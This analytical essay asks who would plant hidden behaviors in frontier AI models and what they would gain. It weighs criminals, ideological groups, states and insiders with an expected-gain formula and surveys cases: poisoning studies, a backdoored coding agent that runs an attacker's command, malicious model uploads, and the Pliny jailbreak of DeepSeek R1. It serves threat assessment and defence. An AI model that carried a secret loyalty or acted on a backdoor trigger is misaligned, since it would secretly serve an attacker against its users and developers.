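# Who Would Plant Hidden Behaviors in Frontier AI Models, and What They Would Gain

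## Planted behaviors, and how to weigh what one is worth

A large language model learns its behavior from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The developer first trains the model on a vast body of text (pre-training), then uses smaller datasets to shape how it responds (post-training). Anyone who can alter the data or the finished model can change what the model does, and the change may leave nothing as easy to read as a suspicious line of code. A planted behavior is one that someone deliberately put into a model and concealed from its developer, its users or its auditors. The attacker is whoever put it there, inside the company or outside it.

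That definition excludes the odd behaviors that models often pick up by accident, since no attacker is involved. It also excludes open favoritism. If a company announces that its assistant recommends the company's own products, customers can object or go elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, make a similar distinction between secret and declared loyalties, and think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with the declared ones. They also mention a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) that systematically consulted one particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Unless someone arranged that on purpose, it only illustrates what a planted behavior might look like from outside.

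Planting a hidden behavior is worth the effort because people now hand so much work to AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also cite a rise in the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. They expect the incentive to tamper with AI systems to grow as reliance on them grows. A government that learns its rival's bureaucracy runs on AI agents has a new reason to want those agents to serve its own interests.

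### Bias, backdoor, secret loyalty

Some tampering only makes a model slower or less capable. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and distinguish it from subversion, where the model comes to serve the attacker's ends. Subversion is the more interesting case for a study of motives, and they divide it into three kinds.

A steady bias appears whenever its subject comes up. For example, a chatbot might portray the Chinese Communist Party favorably every time someone asks about Chinese politics. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about this kind of behavior because an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions, though they concede that people will disagree about what counts as a neutral answer.

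A backdoor is a behavior that stays hidden until a particular signal, the trigger, is present, so an evaluator who never encounters the trigger sees only a normal system. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound programs but leave a subtle security hole when it recognizes the software of a US government agency. A military drone might work perfectly in trials but fail to engage any vehicle with a certain marking.

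A secret loyalty is a disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without disclosing it. The principal can be a person, an organization or a state. Suppose a ministry uses a model to draft papers and screen job applicants, and the model secretly serves the chief executive of the company that built it. It softens a memo on regulating the company, and months later it ranks a known critic of the company low on a shortlist. Nobody specified either act in advance; the model inferred that each would help the executive. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary post on how a small group could use AI to seize power, compares such a system to a human spy, except that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems.

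These categories overlap more than their names suggest. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "secret loyalty" for a model that schemes on the attacker's behalf without a trigger, and they judge that models at the time of writing could not yet do this. Kwon and colleagues use a wider definition, which covers any model whose outputs or actions advance a principal's interests without disclosure, so the drone that spares one army's vehicles already counts, in a small way, as loyal to that army. The wider definition is better for asking who gains, because it starts with the beneficiary. It also distinguishes secret loyalties from backdoors that serve no principal. In 2025, for example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got text into the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The resulting backdoor let users get around the model's safety guardrails and favored nobody in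 particular.

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates, from a single trigger that the attacker chose to the model continually judging whether to act. Action breadth is how far the model chooses what to do, from performing one act fixed in advance to picking whatever would help.

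Suppose the principal is the owner of a mining company. A model that approves an invoice when it sees a certain reference number, and does nothing else for the owner, is narrow in both activation and action. A model that names the owner's mine as the safest supplier in any conversation about metals has a wide activation and a fixed action. A third model, with a narrow activation and a wide action, might behave well until a message contains an agreed phrase, then use whatever access it has in whatever way it thinks the owner would like. The model that is widest on both scales checks every task for a chance to serve the owner and usually decides not to act.

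Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is most concerned about loyalties at the wide end of either scale. These can be worth more to an attacker because a model that chooses its own acts can exploit an opening that nobody foresaw, while a fixed act helps only if the attacker guessed correctly, perhaps a year ahead, what would be useful. But they are also riskier for the attacker, because a model that uses its judgment everywhere has more chances to misjudge and leaves investigators more conduct to examine.

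### Who can reach what

Much of the pre-training text comes from the public internet, where anyone can publish, so an outsider can try to influence this part of the process without breaking in. But Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot control whether the material survives the developer's filters, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it has the intended effect. They are unsure that anyone could instill a sophisticated loyalty this indirectly.

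Post-training data are mostly private, so reaching them generally takes an insider (someone with legitimate access to the developer's systems) or an intrusion. But outsiders can sometimes influence the data without either, because developers also learn from ordinary users' reactions, which can be insincere. The model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are even harder to reach. Banerjee and Aarne think a developer's routine records would reveal crude changes to the weights, and worry more about someone replacing the whole model with a doctored copy.

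The same behavior may be unlikely to succeed for one attacker and fairly easy to plant for another, because attackers differ in the inside access they have or can get. An intelligence service that recruits an engineer, or steals the engineer's credentials, becomes an insider for practical purposes, while a group of volunteers with a cause will usually remain outsiders. A chief executive starts as an insider and can often override the security controls that bind everyone else.

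### The attacker's reckoning

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard way of thinking about such choices in an essay of 1968. As Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, has it in the reprint, a person commits an offense if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Offenders need no peculiar psychology on this account. Their benefits and costs differ from other people's, and that is enough. Becker writes the expected utility of an offense as

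EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offense, f the punishment in money terms, and U the offender's utility function, which turns money into satisfaction. If an extra dollar is worth the same to the offender at every level of wealth, the expression reduces to Y − p · f: the proceeds, less the punishment weighted by its likelihood.

Planted behaviors call for two changes. Becker's offender keeps the proceeds even when convicted, whereas an attacker whose work comes to light before it has done anything collects nothing. And a planted behavior can simply fail. Later training may erase it, or the occasion it was meant for may never arise. With those changes, and with the cost of trying written separately, the attacker's expected net gain N is

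N = (1 − d) · s · V − d · L − C

- d is the chance that someone catches the attacker before the behavior pays off.
- s is the chance that the behavior works, provided nobody has caught the attacker.
- V is the payoff, meaning what the attacker gains beyond what the best alternative would bring.
- L is the loss if caught: prison, dismissal, sanctions or retaliation, expressed in the same units as V.
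- C is the cost of the attempt, which the attacker bears either way.

An attacker who calculates this way goes ahead when N is above zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that a criminal gang wants to make a payments assistant misdirect money. It expects $2 million if the scheme works and has no other use for its skills, so V is $2 million. It estimates d at 0.3, s at 0.5, L at $1 million and C at $200,000. The first term is 0.7 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $700,000. Subtracting $300,000 for the risk of capture and $200,000 for the cost leaves an N of $200,000, so the gang goes ahead.

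Now suppose the gang could use the same skills to extort $1 million from a hospital, at no greater trouble or risk. The scheme would still bring in $2 million, but V, its improvement over extortion, would be only $1 million. The first term would drop to $350,000 and N to minus $150,000. The break-even payoff, which is (d · L + C) divided by (1 − d) · s, is about $1.43 million in both cases. The alternative moves V from above that figure to below it, even though the model and its defenses haven't changed.

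The formula assumes the gang can fall back on the alternative if the scheme fails. If planting the behavior means giving up the extortion for good, the lost proceeds belong in C, which further weakens the case for trying.

At the other extreme, if the $2 million becomes $2 billion and nothing else changes, N comes to $699.5 million. The cost and the expected punishment together subtract only $500,000. Real attackers with that much to gain tend to have more to lose as well, so L would be higher than $1 million. How likely detection must then be to deter them is a question for the study of deterrence. Still, the arithmetic shows why people who disagree about how large V can get also disagree about nearly everything else.

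Nobody has measured d or s for a real attack on a frontier model, and the formula can't make useful numerical predictions, but it does show which variable an argument depends on. Banerjee and Aarne's claim that criminals would do better with ransomware is about V. Banerjee says the aim should be to make secret loyalties hard enough to install, and the consequences of discovery severe enough, that rational actors do not try. In the formula, this means raising C, d and L and lowering s.

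Becker's model partly answers the objection that zealots and people with grudges don't calculate. It counts income as "monetary plus psychic", so V can include revenge or the service of a cause. The theory doesn't require perfect knowledge or quick calculation, and assumes only that people respond to costs and benefits as they see them. But once V includes satisfactions that only the attacker can value, it is easy to explain any attack afterwards by supposing that V was large, so estimates for believers are harder to check than estimates for thieves. The formula also leaves out attitudes to risk. It treats a certain million and a one-in-ten chance of ten million as equally good, which plenty of people would not.

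### The attacker's gain and everyone else's loss

V measures only the attacker's gain, and the formula for N has no term for harm to other people. Becker separates the two, defining the net damage from offenses as the harm to society minus the gain to offenders. Harm and gain are close for plain theft, because the thief gains roughly what the victim loses, but they differ greatly for many other offenses.

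Spam email is the best-measured example. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants who advertised through them took in about $200 million. That is about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue. The true ratio was probably higher, because the harm figure covers only the United States, while the revenue figure is worldwide and doesn't subtract the spammers' expenses. Judging spam by its income alone would therefore greatly underestimate its harm.

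Tampering with widely used software can be even more lopsided. On September 8, 2025, an attacker took over the account of a well-known programmer and added malicious code to packages that other developers build into their own products. The Defiant's *Massive Software Supply-Chain Hack Targeting Crypto Ends with Pennies Stolen* put the packages' combined downloads at more than two billion a week. The code was designed to steal cryptocurrency, but it took only a few cents. Meanwhile, Protos' *Explained* reported, people across the industry were warned to make no transactions at all. Protos also quoted the head of a security group, who called the outcome a "generational fumble". That is a reason not to read too much into the case, since the attacker may have been clumsy and a better one might have made a fortune. Still, the episode shows that an attacker can get into very widely used software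 and make almost nothing from it.

A planted behavior could open the same gap between the victim's loss and the attacker's gain. Banerjee and Aarne begin by imagining that in 2028 Chinese intelligence subverts a popular coding agent so that it leaves weaknesses in American software. The operatives gain access to banks, military systems and infrastructure. When the developer discovers the tampering nine months later, nobody can tell sound code from bad, and government and industry have to rewrite years' worth of it. The rewriting might well be the largest single cost, and most of it would bring China no revenue, though Chinese software companies do pick up customers in the aftermath. But a rival state, unlike a spammer, can count its opponent's loss as part of the payoff.

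### Five kinds of attacker, and the dispute

Criminals want money and will compare any scheme with their other ways of getting it. Ideological groups, from online movements to terrorist organizations, want to change what people believe or to hurt an enemy. Rival states want intelligence, military advantage and the ability to do damage in a crisis. Company and government leaders could keep or expand their power by using a model that secretly obeys them. Rogue employees act out of grievance or conviction, or because someone has recruited them.

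These categories overlap in practice, especially the last one. An engineer paid by a foreign intelligence service, for example, is an employee acting for a state. Chief executives are also insiders, and Banerjee and Aarne discuss them as such, but the payoff matters here, and a chief executive could gain very different things from a loyal model than a disgruntled engineer could.

Published assessments already tend to point to powerful actors. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, and leave criminals off their main list because such attacks would be unprofitable. *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk for secret loyalties. In a later essay, Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states, and counts roughly 25 principals who deserve high priority, or 500 to 2,000 including every technical insider with access to training.

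Most of these people have little to gain, which could mean that most of them won't try and the risk is small. It could also mean that a few actors with an enormous V account for most of the risk, and everyone else's indifference is no protection against them. But small payoffs may not matter much, because even a small payoff is worth having if the attempt is cheap enough, and an attacker who makes almost nothing can do a great deal of harm, as spammers did. Whether small payoffs keep the risk low therefore depends on how cheap an attempt can get for someone with little to gain, how much damage that person could do, and how much the few actors with the most to gain could actually win.

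## The view that criminals have little to gain

Banerjee and Aarne leave cybercriminals off their list of main threats, which names states, insiders, terrorist organizations and AI systems that have developed aims of their own. They argue that criminals would earn little by tampering with a model compared with stealing its weights, stealing other data or spreading ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They add that tampering takes more technical skill than such a small return would justify.

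They describe one tampering scheme that might make money, then explain why they doubt anyone would bother with it.

### Rigging a model that traders rely on

Suppose hedge funds and banks use a language model to analyze the economy and suggest trades. An attacker gives the model a hidden bias toward one company, buys that company's shares, waits for the hedge funds and banks to follow the model's advice and push up the price, and then sells. Banerjee and Aarne compare this to front-running, in which a trader buys ahead of orders they know are coming.

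If an attacker wants to raise the share price of a mid-sized shipping line, the model might rate that company a little too highly when an analyst at a fund asks it to compare six shipping lines. The attacker profits only if the analyst believes the rating, the fund's managers act on it, and enough other funds do the same to move the price. Any of these people may have other information or distrust the model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore consider the unpredictable influence of language models on real trading decisions a significant barrier.

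The attacker also has to buy the shares before the model's advice raises their price, but can't control when that happens, because the developer decides when to release the model and the funds decide when to adopt it. Buying early ties up money for months, and a fall in freight rates during that time could wipe out the gain.

Market regulators also look for unusual trading. A small purchase would probably escape their notice, but it would earn little. A large purchase of shares in an obscure shipping line shortly before the price jumps is the kind of trade they look for, and the buyer will usually have had to show identification to a broker. The criminal would face these obstacles in addition to the tampering, which is already harder than most financial crimes.

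The attacker needs all of these requirements to be met, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the attacker sees a 50% chance of the planted behavior surviving into the released model, a 20% chance of the funds following it closely enough to move the price, and a 50% chance of the timing working out. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, before accounting for the risk of an investigation.

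Some of these barriers are lower for people who already work in finance. A trader at a large fund has brokerage accounts, buys shares in volume every day and may know which models competitors use. A model's influence on trading also becomes easier to predict if funds let it place orders without human approval. But such a trader has other ways to cheat, including insider dealing, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

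### Attacks that work but do not pay

The trading scheme is one of many possible attacks that hardly anyone carries out. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, tries to explain why there are so many attacks of this kind. Most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, though nearly everyone has a weakness somewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the common idea that security is only as good as its weakest link.

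Florêncio and Herley answer that an attacker who targets a whole population has to make a profit on average. In their example, knowing a dog's name will occasionally get a thief into its owner's bank account, so in theory every dog owner is at risk. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. With invented figures, if each name costs $1 to discover and one in 10,000 opens an account holding $2,000, the thief spends $1 million to steal $200,000 from 100 people, even though each of those people yields far more than the $1 spent on them.

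*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes the constraints on financially motivated attackers in general. Their gains are finite, their costs are above zero, and their techniques must scale. To scale, a technique must either keep costs low as the number of victims grows or efficiently pick out the victims worth attacking. A laboratory demonstration of a planted behavior is therefore weak evidence that criminals will adopt it, because it shows that the attack can work but not how much it earns per attempt, which a criminal needs to know.

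The same line of work also contains an argument against this view. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take effort for each victim from scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims. Tampering with a popular model looks scalable, because the attacker does the work once and every user receives the result. The trading scheme wastes this advantage because its profit depends entirely on the price of one share. A behavior that took a little money from each user would use the advantage much better, as long as collecting from each victim also cost almost nothing.

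### What ransomware brings in

How much criminals would need to make from a planted behavior depends on what they can already make in other ways. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $820 million in payments to ransomware gangs in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expects that total to reach $900 million as it links more payments to gangs. Its estimate for 2024 rose similarly, from $813 million to $892 million.

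Ransomware gangs claimed 50% more attacks than the year before, but the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts that share at 78.9% in 2022. The median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

Those medians may be a poor guide to what a large victim pays. The security company Sophos (2026), which surveys organizations about ransomware, found a median payment of $769,000, down from $1 million in its previous report, and 48% of payments were for $1 million or more. Its median is about thirteen times Chainalysis's, and it fell while Chainalysis's rose. Chainalysis probably picks up many small payments that a survey of organizations misses.

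The total of $820 million a year is firmer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that as many as 85 groups may now be active, which gives a rough average of $9.6 million per group, although a few big groups surely take much more and many take much less.

Now compare a year of ransomware with a year spent on the trading scheme, using the formula for N, the attacker's expected net gain. Only the $9.6 million comes from real data. The other figures are invented:

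- The scheme brings in $50 million if it works, and the chance that it works, s, is the 5% worked out above.
- The chance of being caught first, d, is 0.2, and the loss if caught, L, is $3 million.
- The tampering itself costs $1 million.
- Expenses and the risk of prison eat up half of an average gang's ransomware income, leaving $4.8 million.

A gang that spends the year on the trading scheme loses its ransomware income whether or not the scheme succeeds, so that income belongs in C, and V is the full $50 million. The first term of the formula is 0.8 × 0.05 × $50 million = $2 million, and the expected punishment is $600,000. Whether the gang comes out ahead then depends on how much it gives up.

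| Gang | Ransomware income given up | N | Proceeds needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no other income | $0 | +$400,000 | $40 million |
| Struggling | $200,000 | +$200,000 | $45 million |
| Average | $4.8 million | −$4.4 million | $160 million |

Banerjee and Aarne's argument works well for the average gang, because the scheme's proceeds would have to more than triple before it was worth trying. The argument is weaker for a struggling gang, which would come out slightly ahead on average. But a gang making $200,000 a year is unlikely to have $1 million to spend or the skill to tamper with a leading model, and it would have a 96% chance of getting nothing. More gangs may struggle as payment rates fall, but total ransomware income has held up well enough so far that there is no sign of gangs generally looking for something better.

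### Agents that can steal directly

The trading scheme is a bad bet largely because many people have to act on the model's advice before the attacker makes any money. A coding agent, a program that uses a model to write and run software, can remove most of those people from the process. Companies give these agents passwords, access keys and permission to run commands on their computers. If a planted behavior made an agent run the attacker's command, the attacker could copy the keys or install ransomware without having to persuade anyone.

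This weakens the comparison with ransomware, because a gang might not have to choose between the two crimes. It could use a planted behavior to get ransomware into a company, keeping its existing business but skipping the break-in. In the formula, the gang would then give up little or no ransomware income, and V would be whatever the planted behavior adds to that income.

Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that someone who can alter a model's weights can add a hidden backdoor (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). When the backdoor's trigger appears, an agent using the model runs the attacker's command with whatever permissions the agent already has. The alteration is small and requires no retraining, so it probably takes few resources for anyone with access to the weights.

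*Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent repairing a server behaved normally for three turns, then downloaded and ran an outside script with full control of the test environment. The script only printed a banner, but a criminal could have used almost any other script instead.

The researchers tested three models whose weights anyone can download. One produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger. For the other two, the rate ranged from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the setup. These rates would make s much higher than the trading scheme's 5%, but they only measure how often the model produced the command. A real theft would also require the command to run, the stolen keys to be useful and the money to leave the victim's account. Two days after the first result, *Trained to betray*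 (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described a related danger, that tampered training data or a tampered model could lead a coding agent to run malicious code.

According to The Hacker News, the researchers say that the damage an attacker can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent with access to a company's payment system could be worth more to a criminal than a typical ransom, while one in a sealed test environment with no passwords or internet connection is worth nothing. The attacker can't easily know in advance which kind of agent a victim will run, so Florêncio and Herley's problem of finding profitable targets applies here too.

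It also means that people who deploy agents have a good deal of control over V. Pogorelec lists Microsoft's advice to give agents only the permissions they need, run their code in isolation, restrict their network connections and have a person approve the most consequential actions. A company that did all this would reduce the payoff even if it never found the backdoor.

Detection is also possible. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that agents built on frontier models can identify suspicious changes to the weights. Pogorelec quotes a Microsoft Research post in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison, and that no scan can prove a model safe. Such a comparison raises d for a criminal who tampers with a well-known public model, but only if users make it, and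 many people who download a model for a weekend project presumably won't.

### What criminals have done with downloadable models

Microsoft says it has seen no attacker use its researchers' technique. But criminals have taken a strong interest in Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download, and their uploads are good evidence of what they think is profitable.

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code on a Hugging Face page that imitated an OpenAI release. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the page was among the site's top trending entries and had more than 200,000 downloads. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, puts the figure at 244,000 and says that the malware stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The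 malware infected a computer only if the victim also ran an attached script, so the number of people robbed could be far lower than the number of downloads. The thieves didn't need to train a model, because they attracted victims with OpenAI's name and a copied description, then robbed them with an ordinary malicious program.

Other cases follow the same pattern. In October, Pluto Security found fake copies of the Chinese model Qwen2 that secretly mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network, according to Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026). On November 24, an account published a supposed version of the model Llama whose files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026)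 reports that an AI agent built the program and exposed its own credentials by testing it on its own machine. The security company JFrog investigated and found no real victims, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 related pages the same day.

The most systematic search came three days later. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, about one in 650,000, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two carried a Windows trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. The other three were closer to a planted behavior, because they tried to make AI agents fetch and run a script. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that these three relied on a hidden instruction packaged with the model, so even these attacks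 did not require changing what the model had learned. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, though one file was still available from another site.

These numbers could leave out many cases. A scan for malicious code and instructions would probably miss a behavior that exists only in the weights, and a criminal who planted one successfully would have no reason to announce it. So the known cases can't show that criminals never do this, but they do show that criminals can exploit people's trust in AI models with much cruder methods.

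The crude methods work on AI agents too. In June 2026 a worm, a self-spreading program, got into Microsoft's code repositories on GitHub and used AI coding tools to reach developers' credentials, as Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* reports. In November, someone published two malicious releases of Microsoft's software for building agents. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, found that they collected the keys to victims' cloud accounts. Other attackers use their own agents instead of the victim's. According to Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), they have used an AI tool called ARTEX to search GitHub for exposed access keys, then had agents use those keys inside the affected organizations.

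All of these thefts target the same credentials that a backdoored coding agent could reach. This is a better reason than the ransomware argument for expecting criminals to avoid planted behaviors. Suppose a fake model page would earn a thief $30,000 with ordinary malware and $35,000 with a planted behavior (both figures are invented). The thief then gains only $5,000 by planting the behavior, which has to cover the extra work and the extra chance of failure.

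That difference could grow. If Hugging Face gets faster at finding and removing ordinary malware, fake pages will earn less, while a behavior stored in the weights might last longer. Criminals have followed this kind of incentive before, so better scanning would probably change their methods.

### The leading companies' own models

Almost all of this evidence concerns models that people download and run themselves. The three models that Microsoft's researchers altered were public. The fake OpenAI page exploited OpenAI's reputation but didn't alter any model that OpenAI runs. None of the criminal cases involves tampering with the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, whose weights the companies keep private.

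Criminals could in principle plant hidden behaviors too. Pogorelec notes that a stolen account or a compromised storage system could let an attacker alter a company's internal models. But someone who could change a leading developer's weights could probably also copy them, and might be able to reach customer data. Banerjee and Aarne rank stealing weights above tampering with them as a way to make money. Selling the weights may require a buyer with enough computing power to use them, but a gang could also threaten to publish them unless it receives a ransom, a kind of crime gangs already have experience with.

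The one reason to hesitate over this view is the number of users a criminal could steal from. Suppose a gang planted a stealing behavior in a leading coding agent with a million users. Its figures would match the average gang's in the comparison above, except that the chance of success would rise to 50%, because the agent can steal directly, and the cost of tampering would rise from $1 million to $10 million, because the target is much better protected. The gang would break even at $38.5 million, or $38.50 per user, which is a small amount to take from someone whose coding agent can reach company accounts.

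But a million thefts are hard to hide. If the chance of getting caught before the money arrives rises from 20% to 80%, the break-even point rises to $172 per user. A thief could rob fewer people to attract less attention, but would lose much of the advantage of tampering with a popular model. The attacker who got malicious code into packages with two billion weekly downloads in September 2025 had greater reach and made a few cents.

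## The view that cheap tampering by ideological groups matters

A group fighting for a cause usually gives up no income by tampering with a model, whereas a criminal gang that spends a year on it loses a year of ransomware income. The group's members often work for free, nobody expects a profit, and the alternatives are writing posts, holding protests or, at the violent end, building bombs. An attempt that takes a few volunteers a few evenings can therefore be worth making even if it will probably fail.

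The worry about these groups is therefore mostly that an attempt could be cheap. Cheap tampering matters only if people without inside access can do it and some of their attempts change a model that people rely on. There is much better evidence that attempts can be cheap than that they work.

### What a group with a cause could gain

Terrorist organizations are the only ideological groups on Banerjee and Aarne's list of main threats. They want to advance a political agenda, hold territory or survive American military operations. A tampered chatbot with millions of users could favor their cause, or a tampered military drone could fail to attack their fighters. Less violent groups have other aims. Some opponents of AI want the models to get worse, so that people stop trusting them and companies stop collecting other people's work to train on, and almost any movement likes publicity.

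A changed mind has no market price, but a group can estimate its value from the cost of changing it some other way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million people use a chatbot, one in 20 of them asks about the group's subject, and a slanted answer persuades one in 100 of those who ask. That makes 50,000 converts. If advertising would cost $10 per convert, the slant is equivalent to $500,000 of advertising. The volunteers would otherwise achieve very little with their evenings, so V, the payoff beyond the best alternative, is close to $500,000.

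Now suppose the volunteers have a 1% chance of success, the developer has a 50% chance of finding the tampering first, and the volunteers post anonymously and lose nothing if that happens. Their time is worth $1,000. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.01 × $500,000, or $2,500, which leaves the group a net gain of $1,500. If the chance of success is one in 1,000, or if the slanted answer persuades only one in 1,000 of those who ask, the group has an expected loss of $750. Many volunteers wouldn't try to estimate either number, and few could do so to within a factor of ten.

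In the formula, an attacker gains nothing once someone discovers the tampering, but a group that wants publicity may get most of its benefit from the discovery. News that activists had corrupted a famous chatbot would embarrass the company and advertise their cause, even if the corruption was trivial and engineers fixed it within a day. Better detection does little to discourage such a group unless it also leads to arrests.

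An armed group would gain far more from protection against an enemy's weapons than from converts or headlines, but that protection is also much harder to get. A drone's targeting system presumably learns from images that the military and its contractors keep private, so posting text on the web won't affect it. The group would need someone inside the military or one of its contractors.

### How much text an outsider would need

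Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned training samples however large the model is, at least for simple behaviors. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would put the largest models out of reach for a few volunteers because those models learn from more text.

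The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each set, meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

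One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked in models of all four sizes. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled writing, and with 250 documents the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. This difference in share, about 22-fold, hardly affected the result.

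The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, though further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. This is closer to what an attacker might want, but it relied on post-training data, which outsiders usually can't access.

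The 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, perhaps as much text as three or four novels. A few volunteers could write that much, and quickly with an AI model's help. Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, calls writing 250 documents trivial compared with writing millions. But Anthropic also doubts that the finding helps attackers much. An attacker's main difficulty is still getting chosen text into a developer's training set, and in the experiments the researchers put it there themselves. A real attacker also needs the behavior to survive post-training.

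Frontier models are far larger than any that Souly and colleagues studied. Banerjee and Aarne work through an example with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training text, each nearly 400 times the largest in that study. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough at that size, though the pattern may well continue that far. Banerjee and Aarne cite another study, of 24 models, in which the larger ones learned harmful behavior from small amounts of bad data faster than the smaller ones did.

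Gibberish is also about the simplest behavior to plant. Anthropic says earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or get around safety rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model to carry out complex data theft. The tested backdoor would be of little use to most ideological groups, because a movement that wants converts needs coherent arguments, and one that wants to ruin a product needs damage that ordinary users will see without typing a secret phrase.

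*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that earlier studies of tampering with pre-training data, including Souly and colleagues', tested only what a chatbot writes. It examines whether such tampering can make an AI agent take an action, even after all the agent's later training. For a group that wants to hurt a company, an agent that deletes files would be far more useful than a chatbot that writes nonsense.

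*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) addresses the step that Anthropic considers the main obstacle. It examined text that members of the public can add to other people's websites, and estimated a 0.15% inclusion probability across Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages typical of pre-training data. At that rate, such text could affect a larger share of documents than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of one modern training collection. Outsiders may therefore have more ways to get text into the data than earlier work on Wikipedia suggested.

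### Pliny the Liberator and DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne's main evidence that an outsider can tamper with a leading model is Pliny the Liberator. They report as fact that Pliny backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories, and they add that a coordinated campaign could do far worse. The original account gives weaker support than they imply for the claim that this text caused the backdoor.

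This view comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Pliny had published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models. In July 2024 Dominick Romano, who hosted online discussions about AI, predicted that text planted in public data would take about six months to show up in new models. The following January, R1 dropped its restrictions in response to a short prompt that mentioned Pliny and the jailbreaks. The prompt worked without a live internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that the model must have learned the jailbreaks in training.

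This is plausible, and the timing fits. But they could not see DeepSeek's training data, and they describe no test with a similar prompt that named somebody else. Without that test it is hard to know whether Pliny's text mattered, because R1 seems to have been easy to jailbreak in general. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1 at about the same time, and it blocked none. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened its safety mechanisms. R1 might therefore have complied with Pliny's prompt even if its training data did not include Pliny's repository. It could also have learned about Pliny from ordinary posts and played along.

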